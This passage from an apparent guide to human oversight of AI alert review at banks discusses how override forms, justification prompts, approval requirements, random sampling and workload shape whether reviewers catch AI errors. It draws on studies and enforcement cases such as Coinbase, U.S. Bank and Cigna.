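With Δ at 3, the threshold is 5/15, or 33%, compared with 42% for an equally burdensome form. Blame raises the threshold less because it applies only to mistaken overrides, while every override requires the form. An analyst who is certain that the AI is wrong expects no blame, however severe it would be, but still has to fill in the form. A desk can also impose both, for example if it requires a form and a manager then questions any analyst whose escalation came to nothing. With d and Δ both at 3, the threshold rises to 53%.

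McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty makes people follow the recommendation at least as often and never reduces the organisation's own losses. People act less on information that the algorithm lacks. In some settings, the organisation would do better to give no recommendation. These results are mathematical and don't measure the size of the effect in a real office.

They suggest letting the algorithm withhold its recommendation when it is least certain, so that the person has nothing to depart from and can use their own information freely. A bank could try this on alerts where the AI's confidence is low, though it would lose some useful advice. Withholding the recommendation would not have helped with the shopkeeper's alert, which the AI recommended closing with 91% confidence.

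### The Home Office's one-sided requirement

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials using a UK Home Office immigration tool had to give an explanation if they rejected its recommendation but not if they accepted it. The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), applies written rules to migrants' records and recommends what immigration action an official should consider next. The report says officials also had longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. Privacy International, a campaign group that spent a year requesting documents about IPIC, asked what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from agreeing because it was less work.

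During a dispute over how much of the documentation it had to release, the Home Office said that staff "are encouraged to reject" unsuitable recommendations and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It said that accepting a recommendation does not itself start any action against a migrant, because staff must still enter the action in another system. It also said that IPIC only suggests which cases to prioritise and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

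The Commissioner accepted this account in November 2024 and let the Home Office withhold the remaining passages. But the Commissioner was ruling on freedom of information and did not consider whether asking officials to explain one choice but not the other influences them.

The Home Office's reply answers part of the criticism. Encouragement to reject may make officials less afraid of a mistaken rejection, which lowers W, and the second system gives them another chance to notice a wrong acceptance. But rejecting still takes longer than accepting. The effect of the longer period for changing a rejection is harder to judge. Privacy International treats it as another push towards accepting, but a mistake that is easy to undo also does less harm, which should make officials more willing to reject. Neither document includes rejection rates, so the case is evidence that officials had an incentive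 to agree, but it doesn't show how many acted on it.

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses in the electronic monitoring of migrants. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* objects to "design nudges" that encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It argues that human review is so weak that some decisions may count as solely automated, in breach of Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The group's account of the complaint doesn't mention a decision from the Commissioner.

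A bank could choose the same design without meaning to influence anyone. Overrides are the interesting cases, so a designer naturally asks reviewers to explain overrides but not acceptances.

### An experiment on the effort of correcting an AI

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides direct experimental evidence that extra work discourages corrections. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen presented each figure as an AI's answer, although the researchers had prepared the figures themselves. To reject a figure, half of the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. Everyone saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

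Participants who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections. They missed more of the AI's errors but also "corrected" fewer figures that were already right, as the threshold model predicts. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against the other group's 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

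So extra work shifted people's mistakes towards missed errors without making people worse at the task overall. At an alert desk, missed errors are the more serious kind.

In the same study, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect, though the sum was small. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptics missed fewer errors than people who favoured AI, even though the task had objectively right answers. Two reviewers may therefore respond differently to the same form.

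Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people could judge whether the AI is right while another group makes the corrections. An alert desk already works roughly like this, because an investigator takes over after an escalation. The bank loses the benefit of this division if it makes analysts complete half of the investigator's form before escalating. In the shopkeeper's case, "customer information out of date" is enough reason to escalate, and the investigator can find out where the cash came from.

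The participants were online workers with no stake in the companies, and typing a number is different from defending a decision to a manager. The researchers ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if rejecting an AI's credit recommendation required extra documentation. That situation would be much closer to the alert desk, but the experiment did not test it.

### Reasons that colleagues can read

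Some hospitals and clinics have used the discouraging effect deliberately. Accountable justification is a written reason, visible to colleagues, that software requires when someone departs from a recommendation. In the antibiotic trials, a doctor who prescribed an antibiotic for a common cold saw a short summary of the guideline and a box for a reason. Other clinicians would see the reason in the patient's record, or a statement that the doctor had given no justification if the box was left empty. Cancelling the prescription required no explanation.

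The main trial, published in 2016, followed 248 clinicians in 47 primary-care practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. In practices with the justification prompt, the share of visits that ended in an inappropriate antibiotic prescription fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the prompt can explain only part of the improvement. After adjusting for this trend and the trial's other interventions, the researchers estimated that the prompt cut inappropriate prescribing by 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

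A smaller pilot found no significant effect. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) tested the same prompt on 28 clinicians at one Chicago practice. The odds of an inappropriate prescription were 0.98 times as high with the prompt as without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Prescribing at the practice also fell from 24.7% to 5.2% of visits where antibiotics were inappropriate, whether or not clinicians received any of the measures, perhaps because they knew that researchers were watching. That left little room for the prompt to reduce it further. For both reasons, the pilot is weak evidence against the main trial.

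Persell and colleagues also looked for a likely workaround, in which doctors would record a different diagnosis to make the antibiotic look appropriate, but found no sign of it. A bank that demands reasons for only some types of alert should run a similar check, because analysts may reclassify cases to avoid giving them.

The prompt's effect did not last after the researchers removed it. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) describes a follow-up in which inappropriate prescribing rose again after the trial. Practices that had used the justification prompt no longer differed from the control practices. Practices whose doctors had received monthly emails comparing them with the best performers still had less inappropriate prescribing than the controls. The prompt seems to have worked as an obstacle and taught doctors little,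 so a bank that uses one should expect to keep it in place.

The text that such prompts produce is often poor. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examines 560 reasons from 50 Chicago-area clinicians responding to alerts about opioids, risky drugs for older patients and unnecessary tests. In about a third of cases, clinicians left the box empty and accepted the statement that they had given no justification. Otherwise, they wrote an average of 28.7 characters. Three physicians judged the appropriateness of 65% of the reasons to be uncertain. Typical entries included "anxiety", "discussed" and versions of "benefits outweigh risk".

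The raters saw only the text, not the patient's record, so many of the decisions may have been sound. A phrase such as "benefits outweigh risk" is unhelpful mainly because it would fit almost any prescription, not because it is short. A minimum length would probably produce longer versions of the same phrase.

Accountable justification suited the antibiotic trials because the guidelines advised against antibiotics for the diagnoses studied, so almost anything that discouraged prescribing them was an improvement. An AI's recommendation to close an alert has no such authority, and part of the analyst's job is to contradict it. The method fits better when an analyst wants to close an alert that the AI recommends escalating. At the invented desk, 24 of the day's 100 recommended escalations are actually suspicious, and having to write a reason that investigators can read might stop an analyst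 from closing one of them too quickly.

### Requiring another person's approval

Two randomised trials at hospitals in Philadelphia tested stronger obstacles. Both concerned warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous with some other drugs. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) studied 1,963 clinicians who might order warfarin together with a common type of painkiller. One group saw a passive alert, while the other saw an alert that required a response. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs nsaid customized alert*, describes that response as a "reason for override".

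Clinicians abandoned the order after 25% of the alerts that required a reason and 28% of the passive ones. This difference could easily be due to chance, so requiring a reason had no detectable effect on prescribing. The requirement may have influenced clinicians less than the antibiotic prompt did because colleagues did not see the reasons, but the trials differed in too many ways to be sure.

The second trial used a near-hard stop for orders that combined warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, a doctor who wanted to continue had to call the pharmacy, while the control group got a warning that was easy to override. Penn Medicine, the university health system that ran the trial, reported that clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the near-hard stops and 13.5% of the ordinary warnings.

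The university's review board halted the trial after about six months because four patients had received a drug late: the antibiotic for two of them and warfarin for the other two. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine adds that none of the patients came to harm.

The researchers counted an alert as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so an alert that led a doctor to abandon a treatment the patient needed also counted as a success. The four delays followed 194 near-hard stops, or about one in 50, but more delays would not have made the main result look worse. A bank would make the same mistake if it judged a strict form by how often analysts backed down.

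Reviews of strict alerts are favourable overall, but their evidence is uneven. Powers and colleagues define a hard stop narrowly, as a block that either forbids an action entirely or that only a third party can lift, so a compulsory reason code would not count. According to TechTarget, hard stops worked better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them, but no study compared how often each caused harm. Staff accepted hard stops more readily when they were rare and when the hospital had involved users in the design.

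Alerts also look more effective in studies with weaker designs. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 50 of 56 non-randomised studies reported that alerts improved prescribing, compared with 8 of 13 randomised trials. In *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, which covers alerts meant to stop unnecessary tests and treatments, only 12 of 28 studies had favourable results. A bank should be sceptical of a supplier's before-and-after chart from one client.

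Delay is less of a problem at an alert desk than in a hospital, provided that the hard stop applies to closing alerts, because an alert awaiting a second person's approval stays open only a little longer. If escalating required approval, suspicious money could leave the account during the wait, and an analyst could avoid the approver by closing the alert. When closing requires approval, an analyst who wants to avoid the approver can escalate instead, which wastes an investigator's time but does not hide a crime.

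Even there, the bank should require approval sparingly. If analysts closed 50 of the day's 100 recommended escalations, reviewing those closures at five minutes each would take an approver more than four hours a day. Most of the closures would be correct, so the approver would soon get used to agreeing. Limiting approval to the largest sums, or to the types of alert where earlier mistakes did the most damage, would keep it rare enough for the approver to take it seriously.

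### When to ask for reasons on both sides

If accepting a recommendation also takes effort, only the difference between the two efforts affects the threshold. With a as the effort of accepting, the formula becomes

q > (W + d − a) / (V + W)

When d and a are both 3, the threshold returns to 17%. The software can therefore require a lot of work from reviewers without favouring the AI's answer, as long as it requires the same amount for either answer.

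But removing the bias by asking for more on acceptances adds a lot of work, because there are so many of them. Making overrides easier takes less work. If a list of five codes replaced the longer form and cut d from 3 to 0.5, the threshold would fall from 42% to 21% without any new work on acceptances. A bank that worries only about discouraging overrides should start by shortening the override form.

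The better argument for asking about acceptances is that they include the mistakes the bank most needs to understand. Whenever the AI wrongly recommends closing an alert and the alert then closes, the analyst has accepted the recommendation. If the software prompts for reasons only on overrides, the bank will have reasons on file for the AI errors that analysts caught, but not for these.

When analysts at the invented desk accept a recommended closure, entering a reason code is quick enough to be worth requiring every time, but writing a note is not. The software could instead pick one alert in 20 at random, before the analyst decides, and require a note whatever the decision, so that analysts could not avoid the note by agreeing with the AI. At a minute per note, this would add about 50 minutes a day across all 1,000 alerts.

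A reason for accepting the AI's recommendation is less useful when somebody else will examine the case anyway. For example, an analyst who accepts a recommended escalation sends the alert to an investigator, who will find out whether the suspicion was justified. A reason is also less useful when the stakes are low and the results are easy to reverse, such as when an AI sorts incoming documents into folders. An optional comment is probably enough in such cases.

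If the desk already makes analysts judge each case before seeing the AI's recommendation, it can also remove the bias toward the AI by asking for their reason at that point. Analysts don't yet know whether "escalate" will be an override, so the effort of explaining it cannot push them toward the AI's answer. The software then needs to ask for a second reason only if they change the disposition after seeing the recommendation. This makes it slightly harder to drop a suspicion, which is appropriate when missed cases do more harm than needless investigations.

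For the invented desk, these arguments lead to requirements that depend mainly on whether the alert will close:

| AI recommends | Analyst chooses | Requirement | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Close | Code | Wrong closures are hidden among these cases |
| Close | Escalate | Code, with an optional note | The analyst should face no more work than for closing |
| Escalate | Escalate | Code | An investigator will examine the case |
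| Escalate | Close | Code and a note that investigators can read, plus approval for the largest sums | Nobody else may look at the alert again |

The random notes apply to all four rows, and the codes "other" and "experience suggests a problem" always need a note. Making the note optional is less risky for escalations, because an analyst who has found something usually wants the investigator to know about it.

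Strom and colleagues concluded that hospitals need to evaluate a new alert rather than assume it works, and the same applies to a bank's override form. Before making the form compulsory for everyone, the bank could require it for a randomly chosen half of its analysts for a month. If that half escalated noticeably fewer of the recommended closures than the other half, the form would probably be discouraging overrides, and the bank should shorten it before adding any further requirement.

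## How to divide reviewer time across a large queue

Each review step a bank adds takes time on every alert that needs it, so the bank has to decide which alerts justify the extra time. That depends mostly on how common errors are among them. A bank usually does best to give the most careful review to the closures most likely to be wrong, while still checking a random sample of the rest, because without the sample it can't tell whether it chose the right ones.

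### What a one-minute form costs

If checking a recommended closure takes four minutes, slightly less than an independent reading of the file, checking all 900 takes 60 hours a day. With six productive hours per analyst after meetings, breaks and training, the hypothetical desk needs ten analysts. A form that adds a minute to each closure adds 15 hours a day, or 2.5 analysts.

Suppose also that analysts catch 50% of the day's six wrong closures without the form and 70% with it. The form then raises the daily catch from 3 to 4.2, so each extra catch takes 15 ÷ 1.2 = 12.5 hours. This is a better use of time than the basic review, which takes 20 hours per catch.

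The general formula is

hours per extra catch = m / (g × r)

where m is the extra time per alert in hours, g is the gain in the catch rate, and r is the share of those alerts that are wrong. The bank can change r by choosing which alerts need the form. If the 200 riskiest closures contain four of the six errors, r rises from 0.67% to 2%. Requiring the form only on those 200 takes 3 hours 20 minutes a day and catches 0.8 more errors, at about 4 hours each. Extending it to the other 700 takes 11 hours 40 minutes and catches 0.4 more, at about 29 hours each.

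The gain from 50% to 70% is an assumption, so a bank should test its own form before hiring anyone to fill it in. The form might also make analysts more suspicious of correct closures. If they needlessly escalated one percentage point more of the 894 correct closures, investigators would get nine extra cases a day. At two hours each, those cases would take more staff time than the form.

Reviewers can cost more than the AI they check. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent that handles customer service in a bank. Tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, make up 20% to 25%. These estimates draw on McKinsey's experience with clients and cover customer service rather than alert review, so they are a poor basis for a bank's alert-review budget. McKinsey also expects experts to review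 only 10% to 20% of runs by an agent that signs up new bank customers, whereas the desk reviews every closure.

A later McKinsey report on financial crime lists sampling outputs, instead of checking every one, among the ways to cut such costs. The report also cautions that sampling in regulated work is a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*.

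### When more review finds less

Reviewing more alerts can reduce the number of real cases found, because analysts also make mistakes. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, show how in a simulation of a team that defends computer networks. The simulated software flags 98.4% of attacks. An analyst who reviews a flag confirms 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. If p is the share of flags that analysts review, the share of attacks that the organisation acts on is

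D = 0.984 × [0.9p + (1 − p)]

As p rises from 12% to 100%, D falls from 0.971 to 0.885, and the probability of acting on a false alarm falls from 0.126 to 0.007. No real analysts took part. The researchers chose illustrative values and held the analysts' accuracy constant regardless of how many alerts they had to review.

D falls because the simulated organisation acts on every flag that nobody reviews. Recommended escalations at a bank work the same way. An unreviewed escalation would go straight to an investigator, so review can only reduce the number of suspicious cases that investigators receive. Reviewing recommended closures can only increase that number, because those cases would otherwise be closed.

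The next table applies the simulation's accuracy figures to the desk's 100 recommended escalations. For the 900 recommended closures, it assumes analysts catch half of the wrong ones and needlessly escalate 5% of the correct ones.

| What analysts review | Reviewer hours a day | Suspicious alerts investigated, out of 30 | Needless investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 24 | 76 |
| Recommended escalations only | 7 | 22 | 4 |
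| Recommended closures only | 60 | 27 | 121 |
| Both | 67 | 25 | 49 |

On these figures, reviewing everything catches only slightly more of the suspicious alerts than reviewing nothing. Its main benefit is that it saves investigators work. A bank that worries most about missed laundering should therefore focus its reviewers on the closures.

### A trial with professional analysts

Security teams face a similar queue when employees report emails that may be phishing, meaning attempts to trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. Most reported emails are harmless. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent on this work with 167 professional security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

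Each analyst judged 25 emails. A control group of 52 saw them in random order with no AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and reasons, with the emails it had labeled malicious first. The remaining 59 got the same order but did not know an AI had chosen it. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails collected for the trial, so Bono created errors by swapping its verdicts and explanations. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email it had supposedly flagged.

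The headline results are for a setup where analysts read only the flagged emails and the agent closes the rest. Bono calculated them by combining the analysts' answers on flagged emails with the agent's answers on the others, rather than testing the setup live. If the agent made no errors and about 12% of emails were malicious, analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. With a less accurate agent and 20% malicious emails, they would find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from not reading the unflagged emails.

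Accuracy also improved. The control group's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed threats and false alarms, was 0.53. The agent-assisted arrangement scored 0.93 with the perfect agent and 0.77 with one that missed 20% of malicious emails. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With the less accurate agent, the share of malicious emails found did not differ significantly from the control group's.

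The analysts who saw verdicts judged all 25 emails, including those the agent had cleared. They spent 53% more time than the control group on malicious emails and about the same time overall. But they missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for the control group.

Bono takes this as support for closing cleared emails automatically, since analysts mostly agree with the agent. Yet analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of the emails the agent had wrongly cleared, and automatic closure would miss all of them. The time saved may be worth that loss in a company's phishing queue, but the loss is harder to justify where a missed case can continue for years.

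The control group, which did not see the agent's verdicts, also flagged more of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared (35%, compared with 14% for analysts who saw the verdicts). In signal detection terms, sensitivity was similar in the two groups (about 1.3 without the verdicts and 1.2 with them), but the threshold for flagging an email was higher with the verdicts (0.5, compared with −0.3). These figures are rough because they treat each group as one person. The "not malicious" verdicts seem to have made analysts demand more evidence without making them much worse at telling malicious emails from harmless ones.

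A recommendation to close an alert probably has the same effect. Hiding it from all analysts would remedy this, but if they then flagged 35% of the desk's correct closures, they would open more than 300 needless investigations a day.

### Which errors each way of allocating review leaves unseen

| Allocation | Which wrong closures go unseen |
|---|---|
| Review every case | Those that reviewers overlook, probably more of them as time per case shrinks |
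| Review by consequence and reversibility | Those in cases that look small or easy to undo |
| Review by model uncertainty | Those where the AI is confident |
| Review a random sample | Most of them, though the bank can estimate how many |
| Close automatically and check later | Those that the later check doesn't cover, and all of them until it happens |

Consequence is the easiest basis to defend, and regulators' risk tiers rely on it too. Wei You Pan, an executive at the software company MongoDB, argues in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times) that oversight should depend on customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. But launderers can deliberately make a case look small. Each of the shopkeeper's deposits is only $3,000, so the software should rank the alert by the $30,000 total. Reversibility depends on where the money is. A bank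 can act on a wrong closure while the cash is still in the account, but has far fewer options once the customer has sent it abroad.

Routing by uncertainty means sending a case to a person when the model's confidence falls below a set level. The number of cases sent can depend heavily on how the bank sets up the model. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable versions of the instructions and output format. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that referred every answer with confidence below 0.99 would have sent reviewers 0.9% of the answers under one version and 41.0% under another. At those rates, the desk's 900 closures would produce either 8 or 369 reviews.

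In the version that referred only 0.9% of answers, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, and it scored almost every answer near 1, right or wrong. Yorke notes that the software may have read the score before the model reached its final answer, so the finding applies to this way of extracting scores and does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. A bank could still make this mistake. In the standard version, the rule was useful because the answers it did not refer were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all answers.

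Comparing several versions of the model doesn't solve the problem either. For 191 questions, all eight versions chose the same topic, which differed from the human coders' choice. The AI was 91% confident about closing the shopkeeper's alert, and another version reading the same out-of-date file would probably close it too. A rule based on missing evidence would work better here, such as sending a person every alert on a business if the bank hasn't confirmed in the past year that it is open.

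### Three analysts and 20,000 cases a week

A bank can also rank cases by risk and review as many as its staff can handle. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at OCBC, a Singapore bank. It looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. A statistical model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. A language model then turns the main reasons for each high score into a short explanation.

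In its first month of live use, with three full-time analysts, the system produced 302 alerts, compared with 211 a month under the old fixed rules. Analysts confirmed 89% of them as mules, up from 61%, which means roughly 269 confirmed mules instead of 129, with fewer false alerts. These figures compare two periods at one bank, and the analysts who confirmed the cases had read the AI's explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree.

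The 89% also does not account for mules that the system did not select. In tests on earlier cases, about one in five true mules scored below the alert threshold. Zhang and colleagues could test only reviewed cases, so the share of mules missed among all customers may be higher.

A model can have high precision and still miss most laundering. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, tested a similar model on 1.43 million synthetic transactions, of which about 1,400 (0.1%) were laundering. With the threshold set so that about nine in ten alerts were correct, the model caught 64 laundering transactions and missed about 95% of them. An analyst who reviewed only its alerts would have thought the model excellent, because the alerts did not include the transactions it missed.

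OCBC's analysts proposed watching accounts for a few weeks when their alerts look suspicious but involve little money so far, because bad transactions often follow in that time. A desk that closes low-risk alerts automatically could do the same by reopening an alert if the customer makes another unusual deposit within a month.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank prevented an account that had triggered one of its monitoring rules from triggering a new alert for 90 days, however suspicious the account's activity became. In 2013, a limited review of three of the rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

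### Why a random sample must remain

U.S. Bank also limited how many alerts its software produced each month, which let it employ fewer investigators. For several years, staff tested the limits by reviewing a sample of the alerts just below them. In November 2011 they found that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 but kept the limits. A later review of the suppressed alerts produced 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty for this and other failures.

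The software used rules, not AI, and cases just below a limit are probably more suspicious than the others the bank ignored, so 50% is not an estimate for all of them. Without the tests, though, nobody would have had any figure. An alert desk that reviews only what its risk ranking selects likewise has no figure for what it misses. It finds errors only in the alerts it reviews, and if the bank then retrains the ranking on those errors, the software will keep selecting the same kinds of alerts.

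Here are four plans for the invented desk. Each assumes that analysts catch 50% of the wrong closures they review without the form and 70% with it, and that a review with the form takes five minutes. The last column shows the results if the ranking is no better than chance.

| Plan for the 900 recommended closures | Hours a day | Errors caught, out of 6 | Errors caught if the ranking is useless |
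|---|---|---|---|
| Review all, with no form | 60 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Review all, with the form on all | 75 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Review all, with the form on the riskiest 200 | 63 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Review the riskiest 200 and a random 70 of the rest, with the form; close the others automatically | 23 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

With automatic closure, reviewers catch almost as many errors as they would in a basic review of everything, in well under half the time, if the ranking works, but fewer than half as many if it is useless. The bank can use the random 70 to check whether the ranking works. Over a month of 21 working days, reviewers should find about three wrong closures in the sample if it does and about seven if it doesn't. Chance could easily hide that difference in one month, but after three months the expected totals are 9 and 21.

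Even if reviewers find no errors in the sample, the AI may still be closing some cases wrongly. When reviewers check n random cases and find no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. A month's sample contains 1,470 closures, so the limit is about 0.2%, or 1.4 wrong closures a day among the 700. If reviewers catch only 70% of the errors in the cases they check, the limit rises to about two a day. The bank should therefore give the sample to its best analysts and hide the AI's recommendation from them until they have judged the case.

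A sensible bank would start by reviewing every closure and requiring the form on the riskiest 200. It could consider automatic closure once several months of random checks show that the ranking works. The software should draw the sample for these checks from all the remaining closures, including small and routine ones, and managers should not be able to cancel it in a busy week.

### Backlogs and daily targets

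The most striking error rates from a real compliance team come from a backlog at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023), the company's settlement with New York's financial regulator, describes more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts at the end of 2021. Coinbase hired over a thousand contract workers to "burn through" them and told the regulator in April 2022 that the backlog was gone.

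An outside audit firm then checked samples from three contractors that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half failed the quality check. For one contractor, 96% of 186 sampled alerts of one kind failed. Coinbase's reported backlog was therefore at its lowest just after the poorest reviewing. An alert can fail a quality check because of poor documentation even if the reviewer reached the right answer. But the regulator found possible money laundering and drug trafficking that Coinbase had initially missed because of the backlog. Coinbase had not properly tracked who attended its training and at first had no system for auditing the contractors' own quality control.

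A desk can fall behind quickly without a large rise in volume. Ten analysts with six productive hours each can check 900 closures a day at 4 minutes per closure. If 990 arrive each day, the backlog reaches 1,800 after four weeks, which is two full days' work. The manager could instead raise each analyst's daily target from 90 to 99, but that cuts the time per closure to about 3 minutes 40 seconds, and the daily count won't show which checks the analysts dropped.

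A target that counts only closures also discourages escalation. If escalating takes ten minutes, an analyst who does it gives up two and a half closures. This penalizes overriding the AI and affects the analyst's threshold in the same way as the longer form. Counting an escalation as two and a half closures would remove the penalty. Bono's trial went further. It gave analysts four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, then paid them according to both score and speed. This was possible because Bono knew the right answers, which a bank knows only for cases it has prepared itself.

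The bank should decide before a surge what it will give up. It would lose little by dropping the form on low-risk closures, but much more by shortening the review of the riskiest 200 or cancelling the random sample. Coinbase tried to train its contractors when its backlog was already an emergency, so the bank should also train staff from other departments in advance.

### The reviewer's day

Real workloads vary too much for an industry average to be very useful. OCBC's 302 monthly alerts come to about five per analyst per working day, while each analyst at the invented desk checks 90 closures. Deciding whether a customer is a money mule presumably takes longer than checking a proposed closure. At U.S. Bank, which had about 30 investigators, a review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that over 57,000 customers had triggered alerts and the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

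Checking an AI's work can also be dull. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with 12 people experienced in marking psychology or computer-science tests. They had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves but soon found this impossible. Many said they felt frustrated, bored or tired.

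Participants wanted a clear explanation of their role, help finding the most important cases, reminders to take breaks, and contact with other reviewers. One participant, who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group did. Participants also considered checking whichever tests were easiest or most fun. Analysts who review alerts will probably be tempted to do the same, so the software should assign alerts instead of letting analysts pick from a list.

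Two groups designed screens that did not ask for a decision on each answer, so that reviewers wouldn't re-mark everything. A bank that requires a person to approve every closure can't use that design, but it can give each analyst enough time for the work it requires and list the facts to check for each type of alert.

The workshops were too short to measure fatigue over a shift, and the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues does not model it. A bank can look for fatigue in its own logs if the software assigns alerts in random order, so that morning and afternoon alerts are equally suspicious on average. If analysts open fewer documents or escalate fewer alerts in the afternoon, they are probably tired or rushing to meet a target. The bank could move the riskiest alerts to the morning, but it should keep assigning some alerts in random order to see whether afternoon reviews improve.

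Giving each analyst a mix of closures and escalations may also help. With an eleventh analyst to cover the recommended escalations, each person could handle about 82 closures and nine escalations a day. Regular escalations would make the day less monotonous and remind analysts what a suspicious file looks like. They may not make anyone better at spotting the rarest laundering patterns, since the players in Mitroff and Biggs's game adjusted to the frequency of each item separately. Analysts could learn about those patterns from each other, for example in a short weekly meeting to review the strangest closures that somebody caught.

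## How to test whether reviewers catch errors

The staffing plans for the alert desk assumed that analysts catch 50% or 70% of the AI's wrong closures. A real bank can measure this rate by putting alerts with known answers into the queue, or by having a second analyst repeat some reviews without seeing the first result. Ordinary review records can't be used to measure it, even if they are complete, because a missed error looks the same in them as a correct closure.

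An analyst in a hurry can open the required documents, wait a minute, choose "payment matches documented invoice" and close the alert. Every field is then filled in, even though the analyst never compared the invoice with the payment.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-known allegation of approval without reading concerns Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The process, called PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), doesn't use a language model. Software checks each treatment against a fixed list of those Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis and sends mismatches to a company doctor. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patient files, and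 one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

The 1.2-second figure comes from internal company documents. It is an average over batches, so some doctors may have read a few claims carefully and signed the rest unread. But they can't have read many, because 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each take 100 hours, and spending two minutes on one claim in a hundred would use all of that time.

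Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other figure. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

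A doctor who only repeats the software's comparison of two codes with a written policy can't notice when the list is wrong for a particular patient, though Cigna reasonably points out that this comparison takes far less time than reading a medical history. Cigna refused to pay for one man's $350 vitamin D test, and on appeal a second company doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, even though the test had just found one. An independent reviewer sided with him seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of appeals would have been weak evidence that the denials were right.

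Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) ended their claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a health plan in its members' interests. The plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and the judge held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge had to treat the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors spent or what they read.

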